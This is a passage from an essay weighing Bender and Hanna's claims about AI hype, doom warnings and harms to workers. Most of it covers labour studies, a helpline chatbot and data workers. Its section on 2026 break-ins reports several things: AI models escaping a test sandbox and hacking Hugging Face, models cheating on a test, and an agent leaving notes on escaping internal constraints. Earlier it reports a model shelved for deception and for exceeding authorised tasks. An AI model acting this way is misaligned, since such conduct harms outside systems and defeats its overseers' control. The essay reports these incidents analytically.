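Warnings that don't require a company to change its behavior also fit the claim that they are marketing. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause work on the most advanced models. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute saw this as a way "to manufacture public trust". The option to pause doesn't slow a company's work until someone uses it, and Anthropic released a record-setting model that November.

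Other warnings came from people who gave something up. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made the current systems possible, sold his company to Google for $44 million, worked there for a decade, and left in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He was still saying that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control when Forbes Australia published "'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell..." (November 2026). In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. A few weeks later Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, published "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (October 2026). Bengio has founded a safety nonprofit, so he has some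 interest in where such people go next, but urging a company's best staff to quit is poor marketing for that company.

Bender and Hanna have partly answered this. On the Sanders episode, Hanna said that Hinton and Bengio had "gotten lost in the sauce", and Bender spoke of the "siren call" of being the hero who saves humanity. Vanity is a possible motive, and Hinton would not be the first eminent scientist to misjudge a question outside his own experiments. But vanity is a different motive from profit. If critics attribute the sellers' warnings to greed and everyone else's to vanity, they can explain every possible warning without examining its content.

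The companies' own conduct gives the claim mixed support. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026) quotes Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, joking in August 2026 that "no model is ever high risk according to our internal eval". One would expect the opposite from firms that advertise danger, although OpenAI has since given two models its "Critical" rating for hacking. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026). The reported faults were deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A company might boast that its product is too powerful to release, but hardly that it lies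 to customers and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI released a successor in November, so shelving Astra set it back only by weeks.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. The plaintiffs quote the companies' leaders on the threat to humanity, according to Claims Journal's "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development" (November 2026). The suit doesn't show whether the leaders meant their warnings as marketing, since advertising can backfire. But the companies' lawyers now have a reason to keep the leaders quiet, and whether the warnings stop will be a better test of the marketing claim than anything said in 2023.

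According to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), the investor David Sacks also accuses Anthropic of fear campaigns. He says the company wants a regulator that will protect it from competitors, and he favors less regulation. Bender and Hanna make much the same accusation but want stricter rules. Even proof of fearmongering would not settle whether to regulate more or less.

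### The 2026 break-ins

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a sealed environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face confirmed the intrusion, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the models were trying to cheat on the test and that some people called the affair a marketing stunt. *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* argues that OpenAI needs ever larger investments and has told stories of this kind since it announced GPT-2 in 2019.

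A stunt would have required help from the victim and from OpenAI's competitors. The victim confirmed the break-in, and the competitors soon reported their own incidents. "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. Meta and Google confirmed similar events. The European Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report (December 2026).

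A milder suspicion remains that OpenAI turned a real embarrassment to its advantage. Days after the disclosure, Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI progress is supposed to run beyond human control, and that it would be "awesome for the world". This makes him a strong example for Bender of someone who is both a booster and a doomer. According to its listing, the 3 August episode of Bender and Hanna's Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 criticized his claim and talk of "mathy maths combusting into consciousness". Experts at the University of Sydney also disputed the singularity claim, saying that AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter.

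The intrusion itself is harder to dismiss. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport addresses the most quoted part of OpenAI's account, a line from a model's working notes that calls the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking" and adds, "We should not." He points out that a language model produces such lines in response to prompts from another program, and he sees no plotting mind behind them. He may well be right, but that would not make Hugging Face's servers any safer. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* cites a Reuters report that an agent had also left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints.

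In Bender and Hanna's 2024 episode *About That 'Dangerous Capabilities' Fanfiction*, Bender and the computer scientist Ali Alkhatib went through a Google DeepMind paper on testing models for dangerous abilities. The episode's notes dismiss the paper as "wild speculations". Bender and Alkhatib reasonably complained that Google had avoided peer review, but the word "fanfiction" is harder to defend now that Google has confirmed that its model got into other companies' systems.

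Yet these events also support Bender and Hanna on accountability. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. People made that mistake, and a headline about a rogue AI hides their role. On the Sanders episode, Bender described agents as text machines that somebody has "hooked up to other software", so that random actions follow. She is right that somebody has to connect them, but "random" does not describe how two OpenAI models got through a network's defences in every completed run of the British institute's hardest test. Their safeguards were off in that test, and no defenders were at work.

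The break-ins were present harms, with identifiable victims and companies to hold responsible. They were also small instances of what doomers have long predicted, a system that pursues its task past the limits people set for it. A legal duty to isolate such tests properly would satisfy both camps. The step from a server break-in to human extinction is still a forecast, and the incidents make only the first part of it more credible.

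### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

Hanna's example of distraction is SB 1047, a California bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. On the Sanders episode she said that it "foreclosed a lot of other policy" on discrimination, labour, copyright and data. The record of 2024 only partly fits this claim. A bill against discrimination by automated decision systems stalled that year, but in the same week that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he signed a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. To support her claim, Hanna would need evidence that legislators dropped the discrimination bill because SB 1047 had used up their time.

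Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect on public opinion in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout. The finding may not apply to senators' time or research budgets, because an hour or a dollar spent on one issue can't be spent on another.

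Even there, the signs that talk of doom crowds out other concerns are weak. Bender argued that the Senate had already paid doom too much attention because Schumer gave it one of his nine AI forums, but that left eight for other subjects. The hosts accuse Sanders of losing his way, yet a few weeks before his panel he had appeared with leaders of the nurses', teachers', flight attendants' and auto workers' unions. Maréchal, who attended, said that he was "really on point" about labour apart from a few doomer phrases. "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI" (Our World in Data, November 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Two months after that poll, by Bender and Hanna's own account, voters widely rejected new data centres.

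Maréchal says colleagues at progressive nonprofits often propose an alliance with the doomers because the same policies would serve both groups. She calls that impossible because the extinction risk is "made up". Her conclusion doesn't follow, since a rule requiring companies to report incidents protects people whatever its supporters believe. A stronger objection would be that the two groups' policies only partly overlap. A limit on training the largest models would not have helped Porcha Woodruff, for example, and a ban on police face matching likewise would not have kept intruders out of Hugging Face.

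Bender and Hanna's most recent reply, an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 recorded on 16 November 2026, is about party politics. According to the show, leading Democrats took the election results as a reason to get closer to the technology industry and "'AI safety' grifters". The episode's references list an article on the party's AI safety plans for 2028 alongside one on a permitting bill that critics call a "massive giveaway" to data-centre companies. This charge is narrower than the one about the two sides of a coin, and people can check it by seeing whether the politicians who take up AI safety also vote for the bill.

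## The claims about harm to workers, and the remedies proposed

Bender and Hanna accuse doomers of pushing aside present harms, which are largely harms at work. People arguing about AI and work tend to conflate three claims: that AI replaces workers, that employers use the promise of AI to cut pay and worsen conditions, and that AI depends on badly paid people whom customers never see. Bender and Hanna mostly scoff at the first claim and focus on the other two.

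The cover of the British edition of Bender and Hanna's book gives the answer "LOL" to the question of whether AI will replace all our jobs, even those of doctors, teachers and care workers. According to the cover, technology companies want to replace meaningful work with "jobs that treat people like machines". The chapter on work is titled "Leisure for Me, Gig Work for Thee". In November 2025 the two devoted an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 to a Senate report that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. Their references include a paper co-written by the economist Anders Humlum, "Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects".

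Hanna put the alternative most clearly to Business Insider in October 2024, in a statement reproduced on the book's website. She said that in the near-term dystopia, employers buy tools based on the sellers' promises, then "lay off full-time workers and hire them back at a reduced rate". This can happen even if the tool falls short. The employer then still needs people, but they have lost their old contracts and have less power to bargain over new ones. Hanna was describing a future she feared, and she gave no figure for how often it had happened.

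Zitron shares their distrust of the people selling AI. In June 2025 he released a monologue called "The AI Job Loss Con". In *Sincerity Wins The War*, an article in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, he complained that news outlets had reported an AI executive's "completely made up figure" as fact. He accepted that AI was taking some jobs, but saw "little or no research" suggesting that this was happening at scale, and he doubted that the lost jobs had gone to software that could do them as well as a person. He mostly blames AI executives for promoting forecasts of job losses, whereas Hanna blames employers for acting on them.

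### The eating-disorder helpline

A helpline in the United States replaced its staff with a product that could not do their work. The notes to a Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 episode about crisis lines cite the workers' statement.

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) had run its helpline for twenty years. Fortune (2023) reported that six paid employees supervised roughly 200 volunteers, who took calls from nearly 70,000 people in a year. The paid staff petitioned management in September 2022, according to Tech Workers Coalition's *Chatbots Can’t Care Like We Do* (2023), and later formed a union. Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization* recounts that executives decided to replace the staff with a chatbot named Tessa four days after they unionised. Abbie Harper, one of the workers, called the decision "union busting, plain and simple".

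Management denied any connection with the union. The association's vice president, Lauren Smolar, said that some callers were waiting a week or more for information, which she called unacceptable, and that relying on volunteers for a growing number of calls exposed the association to legal liability. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* quotes another explanation, that the association now counted as a mandated reporter, legally required to report certain dangers to the authorities, and that this was raising its insurance premiums.

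Tessa chose from a limited number of prepared responses about avoiding eating disorders and was not a large language model. One of its designers, the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, said it was never meant to offer "a listening ear". In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, published what Tessa told her. She told the Daily Dot that it advised her to limit processed and sugary foods, count her calories and weigh herself often. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA suspended the chatbot.

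The association had already been warned about Tessa. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity, took screenshots of it telling her to choose "healthy" snacks over a bag of chips, and Michigan Public (2023) reported that NEDA had seen them and passed them on. The screenshots also support management's case a little, because they prove that Tessa was in use months before the staff lost their jobs. NEDA therefore did not create it in response to the union, although this does not explain the four days.

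The helpline supports Bender and Hanna's view that an employer can act on a promise about a product that turns out to be false, but its workers were replaced, not rehired on worse terms. The one broad figure on rehiring comes from the workplace-data company Visier, which examined records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of those laid off went back to the same employer, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). The figure does not include what they earned on their return, and it would also miss anyone who came back through an outside contractor.

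After cutting a quarter of its workforce between November 2022 and May 2023, Meta rehired dozens of those workers at lower salaries, according to EMARKETER's *Meta rehires alumni at lower salaries in strategic pivot*. But the cuts were part of Mark Zuckerberg's general drive for efficiency, so an employer can follow Hanna's pattern without mentioning AI. Andrea Derler of Visier called AI a "very convenient explanation for layoffs", which suggests that some employers would have made the same cuts anyway and given a different reason.

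### The people who label the data

Data work means labelling, rating and moderating the material that AI systems depend on. Workers draw boxes round pedestrians in photographs, mark posts as hateful, or choose the better of two chatbot answers. Rest of World, a magazine about technology outside the West, published an excerpt from the book as "The hidden labor that makes AI work". This Is Hell!'s *Recognizing AI Hype and How People Can Fight Back* (2025), an interview with both authors, criticises the technology for depending on "exploitative labor conditions" as well as stolen work.

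There is plenty of evidence that data workers are poorly paid. Noema's *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* reports that companies recruit people from poor populations for repetitive tasks and pay as little as $1.46 an hour after tax. The researcher Milagros Miceli says in RESET's *"Magic" AI Is Exploiting Data Labour in the Global South* that most data workers are paid only for completed tasks, which comes to at most $2 an hour in Kenya and $1.70 in Argentina, while pay in the United States starts at $18. These comparisons don't adjust for the cost of living, but in any country, workers paid by the task risk earning nothing when no tasks are available.

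American data workers have some of the same complaints. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* documents low wages, unpaid training, time spent waiting for work and no mental health protections. The union also reports that workers value the flexibility.

Venezuelans became some of the AI industry's most important data workers while their economy was collapsing, according to the Yale scholar Julián Posada, who told their story in a book and in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*. He argues that the platforms profit from such crises because people with few other choices accept poor terms. He also says similar terms are now spreading to doctors and lawyers. If so, professionals may first encounter gig work as suppliers of training data, and AI may affect their working conditions even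 if a chatbot doesn't take their jobs.

The number of people who do this work is uncertain. The sociologist Antonio Casilli puts it at more than 160 million in Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South*. Any estimate depends heavily on how the work is defined. For instance, an essay from the Social Science Research Council counts ordinary users who correct a system's output for free as part of the hidden workforce.

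This is the best supported of Bender and Hanna's claims about labour. It does not depend on their low opinion of the technology, because a company that built a flawless chatbot would still owe its labellers decent pay.

### What the employment and pay figures show

Zitron's remark about the lack of research is now out of date. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in work where AI does a task outright instead of helping a person do it, and the effect was mainly fewer jobs, not lower pay. These findings are evidence that AI is replacing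 workers, which Bender and Hanna play down, and evidence against the general cut in wages they fear.

A year later the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US looked at office work as a whole. They projected the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment forward and compared it with the actual number of jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that there were about 31.9 million jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million projected. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote of the missing workers, "They're not being hired in the first place."

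Those figures fit AI replacing entry-level hires, but not layoffs followed by rehiring at lower pay, because the people affected were never hired. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as possible causes, and the size of the gap depends on whether growth would otherwise have continued on its earlier trend. Their evidence from job advertisements is somewhat better. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while across the broader economy it barely changed.

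*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reported that RAISE US's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Such companies might welcome a finding that their products are powerful but dread a finding that they are to blame for lost jobs, so it is hard to say which way their interests would bias the result.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the asset manager Apollo Global Management, comes closest to testing Hanna's fear about pay. It sorts 321 occupations by how much people actually use Anthropic's Claude for the tasks involved, then compares heavy-use occupations with the rest before and after ChatGPT's arrival. Real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the heavy-use group, with no detectable change in employment. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, while top earners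 saw no significant effect.

This is almost the reverse of the Stanford finding, and the difference in method explains only part of the disagreement. Young people are a small share of most occupations, so a fall in their employment might not show up in an occupation's total. But if employers hired fewer beginners, who earn less, average pay should tend to rise, and Edlich and Slok found that it lagged.

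Even if the wage result holds up, it doesn't establish the cause Bender and Hanna have in mind. A firm might hold down pay because it has convinced staff that a machine could replace them, or because a machine now does the hard part of the job well and many more people can do the rest. In the second case the product works, and hype has little to do with the lower pay. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to follow the same workers' pay at firms where AI tools performed well and at firms that bought or announced tools that failed. An economist interviewed by Platformer doubts that such questions have clear answers, since even after the fact "it's very hard to attribute job loss to technology".

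### What happened to programmers

Programming is where AI tools have advanced furthest, and two large studies of it measured output instead of jobs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, rose from 21.2 a month per developer to 44.3 by April 2026. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that colleagues later reversed did not rise.

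AI accounted for only part of the doubling. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, adjusting for anything that affected all developers in a given month, and their main estimate was a 46% rise. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

The figures on review, in which a colleague checks a change before it goes in, are more informative about working conditions. The load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and more of those reviews were approvals without a comment. Activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Work seems to have become more intense, which is part of what Bender and Hanna warn of, but the tool also delivered much of what its sellers had promised. The study has no data on pay or dismissals.

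Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They matched each new user of AI tools with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when AI tools were less common. With the full set of tools, coding activity rose by 180%, but the number of projects by 50% and finished releases by only 30%. New apps multiplied in several app stores, but total use did not increase.

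Their explanation is that people still have to review, test and release what AI writes, and that more code cannot easily stand in for that effort. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when one input cannot replace another at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. A simple version of their model shows what follows. Let X be the code that AI helps to write, H the human effort at the next stage, and Y the output, and give both inputs equal weight:

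Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. When X and H are both 1, Y is 1. If H stays at 1 and X grows without limit, Y approaches the cube root of 2, about 1.26. Unlimited code would therefore raise output at that stage by only about 26%.

So long as people remain the bottleneck, a firm cannot simply do without them, which favours Bender and Hanna over anyone predicting the end of programming. But a firm that does not want more software can use the productivity gain to employ fewer people. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer's first suggestion to managers is to make teams smaller, though he adds that a firm could keep everyone and run more teams. The bottleneck may also ease as AI gets better at reviewing and releasing code.

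### Refusal, unions and regulation

Bender and Hanna's first remedy is strategic refusal, which means declining to use or accept an AI system where it does harm or isn't needed. Their questions about a system's purpose, data and accuracy are meant to help people decide when to refuse. If anyone at the helpline had asked how NEDA would know that Tessa's advice was sound, Ostroff's screenshots would have been part of the answer.

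An individual worker who refuses to use AI tools can lose their job. He and colleagues cite the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt them. That is a good reason to bargain through a union, which can seek limits on how an employer uses a system before it is introduced. But a small union may not be enough. The helpline's union members lost their jobs anyway, and their statement accuses NEDA of breaking the National Labor Relations Act, the American law that protects the right to organise.

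Data workers face a further difficulty because a platform can move their tasks to another country. Kenyan labellers are organising, and one of them told 404 Media that their fight was with Apple and Meta. The Noema essay argues for supporting organising across borders, which would make it harder for companies to play workers in different countries off against each other.

Bender and Hanna wrote in Tech Policy Press in August 2023 that lawmakers should start from harms already identified, including those to workers, and use them "to plug gaps in existing laws and regulations". For example, a wage law that counted unpaid waiting and training time would help data workers whether or not chatbots understand anything. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, makes a broader proposal to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in care, education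 and public services. He argues that "tighter job markets give workers options". Those options would weaken the threat Hanna describes, because a worker with another offer need not accept the reduced rate.

People who refuse AI systems also give up some that would have helped them. The India Forum's *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science* (2025) says the book gives too little credit to real advances in machine learning. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* cites a 2021 trial with more than 700 volunteers in which even Tessa appeared to reduce the onset of eating disorders, at least in the short term.

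Bender and Hanna reply partly that there is little to lose. In the This Is Hell! interview, the verdict on chatbots is "It is mid", slang for mediocre. That was arguable in June 2025, but it is a poor answer to a programmer whose output has risen by half. Their better reply is to be "strategic", which means asking the seller to show that a system works for a particular job and asking whether a simpler program would do. By that standard, NEDA could have fixed the dieting advice, offered Tessa's prepared lessons on prevention to people who wanted them, and kept the helpline open for those who needed a person.
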